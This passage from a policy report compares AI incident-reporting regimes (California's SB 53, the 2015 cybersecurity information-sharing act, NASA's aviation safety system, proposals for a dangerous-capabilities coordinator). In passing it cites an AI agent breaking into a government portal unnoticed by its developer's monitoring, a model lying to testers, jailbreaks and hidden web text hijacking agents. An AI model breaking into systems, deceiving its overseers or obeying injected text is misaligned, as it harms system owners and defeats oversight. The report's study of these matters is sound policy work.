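SB 53 requires so little that a company could comply without saying anything useful. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary reports are much more detailed, quoting a model's reasoning and describing how the company's own graders failed. Its September 2026 framework also covers incidents that harmed nobody, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). If a law made each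 such case grounds for a fine, OpenAI would have a strong reason to publish less. But OpenAI adopted the framework only after outsiders had exposed the wiki, and it still decides which cases to include.

A short first notice, followed by a fuller account, partly solves this problem. The EU's code requires both, whereas SB 53 only allows a company to amend its first report. The first notice needn't contain much. In its September 10 email, OpenAI told Services Australia in a few sentences how the model had got in, what it had read and what the company's review had not found. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 and could probably have sent most of this information the same week.

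## Legal protection for sharing: the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act penalize companies that fail to report an incident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, often called CISA 2015, removes many of the legal risks of reporting cyberattacks but doesn't require companies to report them. President Barack Obama signed it on December 18, 2015, and companies have shared information under it for more than ten years. The act combines a safe harbor with a use restriction.

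### Why companies kept quiet

Most intrusions happen on private networks, so companies often see an attack before the government does. In May 2000, an information-sharing group of financial companies learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before federal agencies did but did not alert them directly, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS. The virus eventually reached about 10 percent of the world's internet-connected devices.

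Companies that found a flaw in their systems feared lawsuits, regulators, public-records requests and losing secrets to competitors, much as AI developers do now. According to CNAS, sharing could also attract antitrust scrutiny. It is unclear whether any of these fears kept the financial group quiet in 2000. The group may simply not have been in the habit of contacting the government.

### The protections

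The act covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a software flaw, a way around a security control or the address of a server that hackers use. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule that blocks that server. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows companies to share both kinds of information with the government and each other despite any other law.

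**Liability.** Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a company for sharing an indicator in line with the act. But a company that shares with the federal government gets this immunity only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which accepts emails, web forms and automated messages. The exceptions to this requirement are follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared and a company's talks with its own federal regulator. The immunity covers only the sharing, so customers whose data hackers stole can still sue the company over the theft.

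**Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators, or help each other prevent and investigate attacks, without breaking antitrust law.

Officials must withhold indicators from anyone who requests them under the Freedom of Information Act or a state equivalent. This protection is stronger than the ordinary exemption for trade secrets because the agency cannot choose to release them.

**Legal privilege.** A company that gives an indicator to the government does not lose attorney-client privilege or trade-secret protection for it.

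**Regulatory use.** No federal, state or local agency may use an indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over them. Agencies may use indicators only for purposes the Act lists, mainly cybersecurity and preventing serious harm.

This last protection has gaps. It covers only "lawful" activities. The U.S. Code also allows agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity to use what they learn to write new rules, and allows prosecutors to use indicators in cases about espionage, trade secret theft, or computer fraud. An agency could also argue that excluding a risky supplier from its networks is a cybersecurity purpose. The act might therefore not protect a firm from a supply-chain risk designation like Anthropic's.

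To qualify, a company must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose and protect it from unauthorized access. It must also remove any information that isn't directly related to the threat and that it knows is personal information about a specific individual, either by reviewing the indicator or by using software. The company has no duty to share anything or act on what it receives, and no right to get information in return.

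### One report's path through the system

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, launched a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. Suppose a bank discovers that a fake login page is stealing its employees' passwords.

1. The bank's security team writes down the page's address and what it does in a standard format that computers can read, removes the names of the employees who fell for it, and sends the file to CISA.
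2. Software checks the file for personal information. If it finds any, an analyst decides whether the information is directly related to the threat and deletes it if not.
3. CISA removes the bank's name, unless the bank has agreed to be identified, and may add a score showing whether other sources support the report.
4. The indicator goes out to federal agencies and to the companies, state governments and foreign partners that have signed up.
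5. A hospital's security software receives the address and blocks it before any of its staff click on the link.

The last step depends on the recipient. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the DHS inspector general, found that many security products still did not fully support the format. Some organizations also lacked the storage to load every indicator, so they preferred collections chosen for their industry.

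### How many companies used it

The inspector general's figures show rapid growth followed by a collapse.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | — |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
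| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

The number of indicators fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million of them stopped supplying them. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system to the shared one. The inspector general also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants.

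The recovery in 2024 is just as misleading, because one cybersecurity company that joined in March of that year supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the federal one. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The yearly totals also add the collections together, so an indicator that appears in both apparently counts twice.

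The older figures are even less reliable. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022) reports that auditors could not confirm the totals for 2019 and 2020 because CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and gave them contradictory documents. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025), a law firm's summary, puts the 2017 total at 300,000, less than a fifth of the inspector general's figure. The number of participants, which fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024, probably better reflects what companies thought of the system.

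### Protection without useful information in return

The law's protections were the same in 2022 as in 2020, but more than half of the participants had left. A new fear of lawsuits or regulators is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the poor quality of the information participants received is a better one. Organizations interviewed for the 2022 review said most of the indicators lacked enough context to act on. A recipient might get an internet address without learning why it was dangerous or whether hackers were still using it. Some of the addresses were harmless, and blocking them would have cut off legitimate traffic. The auditors had interviewed only eight organizations, but they had found the same problem in their previous review, and the intelligence community's inspector general had reported it too.

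CISA upgraded the system in March 2022, adding room for context and the scores that help recipients filter out weak reports. The number of participants still fell from 135 in 2022 to 88 in 2023. For the 2025 review, auditors contacted 135 participants. Only ten replied, none of them a federal agency, and all ten found the system useful. Organizations that had quit in frustration were presumably less likely to answer.

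Better data would not fully solve the problem, because a participant receives the public collection whether or not it contributes. Suppose an analyst needs two hours, worth $200, to write a report with proper context, and the report would save each of 100 other participants $10. The report is worth $1,000 to the others but costs the analyst's company $200 and earns it nothing. The act reduces the punishment term qC in the earlier inequality, but H, the help a company gets for reporting, stays near zero, so even a company with no legal worries would have little reason to write the report.

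The government could raise H by sharing intelligence that companies can't get elsewhere. CISA gave a small group of infrastructure companies 2,315 classified indicators in 2023. It gave them none in 2024 because it had decided that the results didn't justify the technology and staffing costs. Nearly 2,000 people in the private sector still held security clearances through the department's programs.

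Telling companies how their information was used is a cheaper way to reward sharing. Stephanie Crowe, who heads the Australian Cyber Security Centre, told a conference that companies often never learn what the government did with their information or whether it was valuable. Australia has worked on giving companies this feedback and on laws that limit the information to security uses, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge*. If CISA told the bank in the example that 30 organizations had blocked the fake page, its security team could show managers that the two hours were well spent. In the 2022 audit, one federal agency complained that CISA had been slow even to confirm whether its indicators were adequate.

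At the same conference, David Imbordino of the NSA said agencies and companies should share faster, even when they are less confident in the information. Attackers using AI leave defenders less time, but sharing uncertain information without clear labels would bring back the false alarms that participants complained about. CISA's scores are a reasonable compromise, because a hospital can ignore weak reports while a large technology company investigates them.

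There is a good argument that the automated system's record understates what the law achieved, because the act also protects emails, phone calls between companies and exchanges within industry groups. CNAS credits the act with the growth of information sharing and analysis centers, through which companies in one industry exchange warnings, and blames the automated system's failures on that system's design. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by Congress's audit office, found that the act had improved sharing and that companies previously had no readily available way to share threat information with the government. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) says the act strengthened the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telecommunications networks.

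No published figures show how much sharing happened through these other channels, and companies might have helped the FBI against Salt Typhoon even without the act. The pattern still makes sense because companies in an industry group know each other, face similar attacks and can ask questions, which makes them more likely to get something useful back.

### The privacy objection

In 2015 the main opposition came from civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union. The automated system sends indicators in real time to seven agencies, including the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. Two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures, critics saw this as a new way for the NSA to collect Americans' data without a warrant. They also objected that prosecutors could use the data in cases unrelated to hacking, such as those involving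 a specific threat of serious violence.

Supporters could point to several privacy safeguards. Companies send indicators to a civilian department first, and the president may not set up a second channel at the Defense Department or the NSA. The company and the department each check for personal information. GAO reported that agencies had removed such information before sharing indicators, and CISA told the inspector general that nobody's privacy had suffered in 2023 or 2024.

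This record is reassuring, though it relies heavily on agencies' own answers and mostly covers the sharing of technical data. A conversation with a chatbot can reveal much more about a person than an internet address does, including their name, health and politics. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) asks companies that report an attack on an AI system to include the attacker's prompt and the model's response. If AI developers start sending many such conversations, the old privacy objection will be much stronger than it was for technical data.

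### The lapse and the extensions

Congress wrote the act to expire on September 30, 2025, and let it lapse during a government shutdown. Since then, Congress has passed only short extensions.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The act expires |
| November 2025 | Congress revives it through January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expires again |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signs an extension through September 30, retroactive to the first expiry |
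| September 2026 | Congress extends it through December 11 |

Before the first lapse, supporters predicted severe damage. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer's estimate that expiry would reduce the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent. The lapse lasted more than six weeks, but Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says its impact on sharing appears to have been limited. No agency has published figures for those weeks, so this too is an impression.

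A short lapse is a poor test of what would happen if the act expired permanently, because companies had reason to expect a renewal and the act continues to protect information they shared before an expiry. That protection is a better guarantee than AI developers had for their reports to the Commerce Department in 2024. Repeated short extensions could still discourage an AI developer from building a reporting system, for the same reason as the likely repeal of Biden's order.

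Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants the renewal to address free-speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). CNAS says he has also sought to remove the liability protections. Industry groups told House leaders in July that another lapse would endanger the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, which depends on the act's protections.

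The best prospect for a long renewal is Section 1706 of the House's annual defense bill, which would extend the act through 2035. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress on November 1 to keep the section in the final bill, but the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Later that month, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defense bill's future uncertain.

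### Which AI information is covered

According to CISA, the act protects information about AI only if it qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure. The table applies the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) to things an AI company might want to report. The uncertain entries are interpretations that no court has tested.

| What the company knows | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers are using its model to attack other companies | Yes | Describes a cyberattack |
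| Its model has found a flaw in a bank's software | Yes | A security vulnerability |
| Text hidden on a web page can take over its agent | Yes | A way around a security control |
| A jailbreak gets its model to write attack code | Arguable | The safeguard protects other people's computers, but the user may only have broken the terms of service |
| A jailbreak gets its model to explain how to make a pathogen | Probably not | No computer system is in danger |
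| An unreleased model is unusually good at hacking | Probably not | An ability is neither an attack nor a flaw |
| Its own agent broke into someone's network | Partly | The flaw and the method are indicators |
| A model lied to its testers | Probably not | Unless it also got past a security control |

The first row describes a real case. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's model into carrying out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. Information about the accounts and methods behind such a campaign is much like what Congress had in mind when it passed the act in 2015.

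Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the act excludes anything that "solely" violates a consumer product's terms of service. The same exclusion could apply to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS wants Congress to cover distillation explicitly, and notes that the department's latest guidance on the act, from November 2025, doesn't mention AI.

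If Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 counted as a cyber threat indicator, the Act's ban on regulatory use might have stopped the Commerce Department from relying on the jailbreak to impose export controls. But Anthropic would have struggled to prove a violation, because Lutnick's letter imposing the controls did not describe the bypass and the department did not have to reveal its evidence.

The act protects a company least when it reports its own misconduct. Suppose OpenAI's agent had broken into an American government portal instead of Australia's. OpenAI could have reported the flaw in the portal without being sued for making the report. But the portal's owner could still have sued over the break-in, regulators could have argued that a break-in isn't a lawful activity, and prosecutors could have used the report in a computer-fraud case. OpenAI would also have had to explain what its model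 was trying to do and why its monitoring had missed the break-in, and much of that explanation falls outside the act's definition of an indicator.

According to MeriTalk, Section 1706 would define AI, update the government's sharing procedures and address AI that companies use for cybersecurity. These changes would not clearly extend the act's protections for sharing to information about dangerous capabilities or a model's misconduct. In its playbook, CISA excludes AI safety topics, such as risks to life and health, and tells companies to handle them through their own procedures.

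### The planned AI sharing center

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI-related threats among operators of critical infrastructure. In March 2026 CNAS still described the center as a plan, and there has been no public sign since that it has opened.

Opening the center would not by itself give AI companies broader protection, because the act's definitions would still apply. A company could safely tell the center about a hacked model, but would take more of a risk in describing what the model could do if misused. The center would also need to avoid the automated system's mistakes. Because there are only a few frontier developers, its analysts could read each report and tell the company what they did with it, which was impossible for the automated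 system with millions of indicators a year.

CISA would be the obvious agency to run the center, but the White House left it off its new AI task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts said this could make it harder for the group to work with operators of critical infrastructure. EconoTimes, relaying a Reuters story, reports in *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) that the task force met on November 12 and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Unless Congress renews the act, a bank that reports such an attack after December 11 will not have the act's protections.

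## Confidential reports to a neutral agency: the Aviation Safety Reporting System

The 2015 act lets agencies receive a company's report but restricts what they may do with it. Aviation has a stronger protection, which keeps the reporter's name from the agency that could punish them. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent accounts of mistakes and hazards to NASA. NASA removes the names and passes the lessons to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licenses.

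### Why pilots did not trust the regulator

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, there was no way to share the warning with other airlines.

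The FAA started its own reporting program in the spring of 1975. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive discipline for everyone involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself. The agency offered anonymity only on written request and only as far as the law permitted, according to its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975).

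Pilots had reason to be wary. The FAA ran a near-collision reporting program from 1968 to 1971, but withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that the agency abandoned the program. Participants in its research on near collisions also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they supplied. Eisenbraun (1980) recounts in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that most aviation organizations opposed the 1975 program.

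The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive and analyze the reports. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers were already studying human error in aviation. Pilots' and controllers' organizations agreed to recommend the new system after the FAA accepted some changes, including removing airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. NASA took over on April 15, 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

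The waiver, which supporters gave much of the credit, was nearly the same as one the FAA had offered in 1975. In 1976, however, NASA received the reports and removed names without being asked, and it had an advisory committee from the aviation community. These changes coincided with the organizations' support, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

### The fight over the waiver

In March 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would end the waiver but keep reports anonymous. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but could not pursue another 116 because of the waiver. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

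Representative John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, thought the agency was largely to blame for the lost cases. The rules gave it 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported an incident, and Burton calculated that 28 percent of the cases were lost because the FAA missed that deadline. He attributed another 40 percent to faults in the agency's equipment or procedures.

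Under the compromise that followed, the waiver protects only the person who files the report, and the FAA still finishes its investigation and may record a violation. In return, the FAA adopted a regulation against using the reports to discipline anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

The narrower waiver did not stop people from reporting. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The waiver is still only FAA policy, set out in a circular without the force of law, so another administrator could try to withdraw it. Bond backed down because pilots' organizations and a congressional subcommittee objected. An agency that privately broke a promise to a handful of AI companies would face much less resistance.

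### What NASA does with a report

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone may report, including flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. NASA first checks the reports for crimes and accidents. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with copies of both to the FAA and the names still attached.

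Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They may phone the reporter with questions, and they combine reports about the same event. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report. Fewer than one report in five goes into the public database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

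If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA sends an alert that omits names to the FAA, an airport or another organization with the authority to act, but NASA cannot order a repair. The FAA promises not to seek the reports, and said in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

The system is cheap. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the processing contract at about $3 million a year for roughly 126,000 expected reports, or about $24 each. Airlines forward about 85 percent of these reports, which their employees first file internally.

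### A pilot's altitude error

Suppose that on March 3 a controller clears an airline pilot to climb to 9,000 feet. The pilot misreads a display and levels off at 9,600, and the controller says this may be a violation. That evening the pilot spends half an hour filling in NASA's form, explaining which figures were confusing, and then submits it online.

The FAA already knows about the error from the controller, so it investigates without seeing the report. It finds that the pilot violated an instruction and would normally impose a 30-day suspension. The pilot shows the FAA the stamped strip, and the agency waives the suspension if the error was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also have found no other violation by the pilot in the past five years, and the pilot must have filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date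 when they knew or should have known about it. The finding stays on record, so the pilot cannot get another waiver for five years.

| If one fact were different | Result |
|---|---|
| The pilot files on March 14 | No waiver, because the report is a day late |
| The pilot climbed higher on purpose for a smoother flight | No waiver, but the FAA still can't use the report as evidence |
| The FAA found a violation by the pilot four years ago | No waiver |
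| The plane hits another aircraft | NASA forwards the report with the pilot's name, and the FAA may use it |
| The controller doesn't notice | The FAA has no case unless it hears of the error from someone other than NASA |

Proving that an error was inadvertent can be difficult. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a pilot who missed an assigned altitude of 11,000 feet and filed his report on time. He blamed faulty equipment, but the FAA rebutted his claim. The NTSB, which hears appeals, upheld a 45-day suspension because he had offered no compelling evidence of an honest mistake. A pilot who wants the waiver may therefore do better to admit the error than to contest it.

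In the earlier inequality, a firm that reports a hazard takes on a new risk of punishment, qC. A pilot's report adds almost no such risk, and it also reduces the penalty if the FAA finds out some other way. If there is a 20 percent chance that the FAA would find out, half an hour of paperwork cuts the expected suspension of the pilot in the example by six days. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, says that pilots often file to get the waiver. A waiver would be much less useful to an AI company reporting a problem with an internal model, because outsiders are unlikely to discover the problem.

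### What the reports changed, and what they can't measure

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Many alerts lead to small, specific fixes. In the 1970s a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night followed a controller's directions at 3,500 feet, then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800. It was the second such report, and after NASA passed on the warning, the FAA changed its procedures. In 2023 an alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern near Chicago.

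NASA also says the reports considerably influenced the Sterile Cockpit Rule of 1981, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical parts of a flight. Such broad claims are harder to check, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Bond said in 1979 that the FAA's regional directors had unanimously told him they had learned nothing significant from the system, but the Las Vegas case suggests they were too dismissive.

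The reports cannot show how often something happens, because people choose whether to file. Suppose pilots at one airline make 100 altitude errors and report 80 percent of them, while pilots at another make 200 and report 20 percent. The first airline files 80 reports and the second files 40, so the safer airline looks twice as dangerous. Changes over time can mislead too. Controllers filed 44.5 percent of reports in the late 1970s but 3 percent in February 2026, probably in large part because many now have their own reporting program. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

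### A few companies instead of thousands of pilots

NASA accepts reports only from individuals. Thousands of them file every month, so a report about a missed altitude could have come from almost any airline pilot once the name is removed. Reports from frontier AI developers would be harder to anonymize because there are only a few such companies. If six companies could have filed a report, a reader has a one in six chance of guessing the right one. If the report is about an agent that browses the web, and only two of the six sell one, the chance rises to one in two. The 1976 solution was to delete the airline and the aircraft model. Deleting the equivalent details from an AI report would work poorly, because other developers can learn little from an incident without knowing what the model could do and which safeguards failed.

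*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, suggests replacing narratives with categories broad enough that each contains several reports. If 40 reports a year were spread across ten categories, each category would average one report in a quarterly publication and four in an annual one. Even four reports would not keep a company anonymous if everyone knew that one company had filed them all. Dropping the narratives would also remove much of what makes the aviation system useful, because pilots use them to explain why they made mistakes.

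Trade secrets are another problem. An AI company explaining why a model misbehaved may have to describe its training methods or the design of its filters, whereas a pilot who admits to misreading a display reveals nothing competitors can use. Anyone can search NASA's database for free, and rivals would search an AI equivalent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing trade secrets leads to under-reporting, and suggests releasing different amounts of detail to the public, to people who need to reproduce the failure, and to courts. The agency receiving the reports could keep the full account and send other developers only the part they need to check their own models.

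Since names are so hard to hide, AI companies would have to depend on a version of aviation's other protection, which bars the FAA from using a report even if it guesses who filed it. That rule is simpler in aviation because one agency does most of the punishing. An AI company would need similar promises from the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and state attorneys general, among others. The recipient would also have to be separate from the enforcers. NASA, which collects the aviation reports, is outside the Transportation Department, to which the FAA belongs. CAISI is not as separate, because although it cannot punish companies, it shares a department with the bureau that administers export controls.

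The exclusions would also need rewriting, because many of the worst AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins. Aviation's rules might treat these as possible crimes and send the reports to the Justice Department with the company's name attached. The ten-day limit would have been a problem too, since OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it.

A reporting system for AI could instead take reports from individual engineers, who far outnumber companies. But an engineer has no license for the government to suspend, so a waiver like the FAA's would offer them nothing. They are more likely to fear their employer, who might easily identify them if only five people knew about the incident.

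### What AI proposals borrow

Several AI proposals give a third party a role much like NASA's. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested that a neutral third party collect incident reports under nondisclosure agreements and remove the companies' identities. Such an agreement can prevent leaks, but it would not necessarily stop a regulator from subpoenaing the reports. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) also favored anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party, and pointed out that a developer has less reason to share its failures if it can't trust competitors to do the same. Pilots don't have this problem, because a pilot who files a report doesn't lose business to one who stays silent.

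*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's system as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. SB 53, which California passed later that year, also keeps reports confidential from the public, but it does not separate the reporting system from the enforcer as NASA's does.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites NASA's aviation system as a precedent for merging several reports into one incident and for not treating the number of reports as a measure of frequency. The caution about counts would matter if Congress or the press ranked AI companies by how many incidents they reported, since the most candid company would probably rank worst.

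*Beyond Training* (2026) is closer to the 1976 design. Drawing on Chatzipanagiotis's work on the EU's AI Act, it recommends separating reporting from liability and giving investigations to a body independent of both companies and regulators. It warns that otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicize them.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how to support voluntary reporting of incidents that no law covers as an unsolved question. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to European aviation, where a 2014 regulation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires the removal of names and protects reporters from punishment for honest mistakes. That combination may suit AI better than the purely voluntary American system. Requiring every frontier developer to report would reduce the disadvantage of reporting while rivals stay silent, and banning the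 use of reports for punishment would make it safer to describe what went wrong.

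## Proposals for one federal channel for reports of dangerous capabilities

The federal government has no designated office where an AI company can report that its model could help someone make a weapon. In aviation, by contrast, NASA can forward a pilot's warning to an office able to correct the chart or procedure that caused the problem. In June 2024 a group of AI policy researchers proposed a plan called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. A single office would receive reports of these abilities, sort them by urgency and pass them to agencies that could respond.

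### One coordinator, many defenders

The researchers interviewed 66 experts and borrowed the basic idea from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, often through a coordinator, so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. A dangerous ability is harder to fix, because the remedy may have to come from hospitals, power companies or vaccine makers. The plan therefore tries to give these defenders as much time as possible. It works only if attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it.

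Reports could come from developers, the evaluators they hire, outside researchers, government testers or employees acting against their employer's wishes. The coordinator would send each report to a working group under a lead agency, such as the cybersecurity agency CISA for hacking or the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons. No existing agency is clearly responsible for a model that escapes human control, so the coordinator would handle those reports itself.

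The researchers estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to process between 100 and 1,000 reports. That range still looks reasonable, because ten companies that each tested six kinds of ability on a new model every six weeks would file about 520 reports a year. At that volume, each report would cost about $15,000 to handle. A pilot's report to NASA costs about $24, but a report about a weapon needs much more checking than one about a missed altitude.

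### A report about a toxin

Suppose a company's testers find that an unreleased model can redesign a toxin gene so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognizes it. The table shows what would happen to their report under the 2024 plan and under the arrangements that existed in December 2026.

| Step | Under the plan | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2: testers confirm the result | The company restricts access to the model | The same |
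| March 4: the company reports it | One online form goes to the coordinator | No federal law requires a report; the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISSI, is the likeliest recipient |
| March 5: an official judges its urgency | The coordinator rates it "act", the top category | CAISSI has no agreed public scale for biological abilities |
| March 6: an agency takes charge | Health and Human Services calls its working group together | CAISSI can tell other agencies, but has to find one willing to lead |
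| March 20: scientists check the result | A government laboratory confirms it | Possible, if an agency takes the case |
| April to June: defenders respond | DNA suppliers start screening for what a gene does, not just what it resembles | The company can warn suppliers itself |
| July: release | The model goes first to vetted scientists | The company decides |

The report would probably reach someone today, since the leading developers already work with CAISI. It would most likely stall when an agency had to take charge, because Executive Order 14409 assigns agencies to examine models' hacking abilities but not their biological ones. California might learn of the toxin from the company's next quarterly summary of risks from internal use, but the state's emergency office can't organize a national response.

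The company would also take a legal risk by reporting, because the liability protections of the 2015 cybersecurity act probably don't cover a report about a toxin. Even checking a result can be illegal. A tester who prompts a model into working out nuclear weapons secrets may have broken the Atomic Energy Act, and one who makes a controlled substance to test the model's recipe has committed a crime. Under the proposal, the coordinator would develop legal assurances for people who report such findings.

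Reports about hacking would have another problem, because the plan would put CISA in charge of them, but the White House left CISA off its AI task force.

### What goes in a report, and who reads it

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on what companies should report and who should see it. Three of its ten authors worked on it while at Google DeepMind. The paper divides the information into three categories.

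| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Model design, training data and techniques, planned training runs, current uses | Government |
| Risks and harms | Test results, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Safeguards | Methods of preventing misuse, monitoring, staff screening, cases where these failed | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

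In the toxin case, rival developers would learn that a model had this ability and how to test their own models for it, but not how the company had trained the model. Independent biologists would see the same findings and advise the government. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a new training technique may make a model both safer and more capable, so it is unclear whether rivals should see it.

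The two proposals differ on how much the government should know. Kolt and colleagues want officials to receive details of a model's design, data and training, arguing that they can't judge risks or write good rules without understanding the technology. The coordinated disclosure plan would keep those details out of reports because they are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing model. For an urgent warning, leaving these details out makes more sense. A DNA supplier needs to know which sequences get past its software, but it doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. An agency writing long-term rules has a better case for asking about training, but it could request that information separately.

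Kolt and colleagues propose several incentives for companies to take part voluntarily. Only developers that contribute information would receive it from others. Companies could withhold their names from rivals and outside experts, though not from trusted government recipients, and could send the most sensitive findings to only some agencies. They could also pay a deposit, which would be returned gradually as they reported in good faith.

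The deposit would deter companies most from hiding findings at the start. Suppose a company pays in $50 million, gets back $10 million a year and has a 10 percent chance of being caught if it hides a finding. In the first year, its expected loss from hiding one is $5 million. After three repayments only $20 million remains, so the expected loss falls to $2 million. Keeping the whole deposit until the end would prevent this decline, but fewer companies would agree to pay it.

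Kolt and colleagues propose that any legal duty to report come with a safe harbor, money for agencies to analyze reports, and penalties for companies that misreport negligently or deliberately. These measures would lower q and raise H and D in the earlier inequality.

### Sharing with rivals instead

Companies can also warn each other without involving the government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They used some of this to develop test data and guidance on how models should respond to questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. Their agreement also covers dangerous capabilities, so a member could use it to report the toxin. The Forum has not published any individual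 finding or fix, so the value of the exchange is hard to judge.

The Forum's director told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that policymakers should strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's own, instead of building new ones, because relying on established relationships would be faster (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). That is probably true for jailbreaks, which developers can fix themselves. But the Forum can't run a government laboratory or organize a public health response, so the toxin report would still need to reach an agency.

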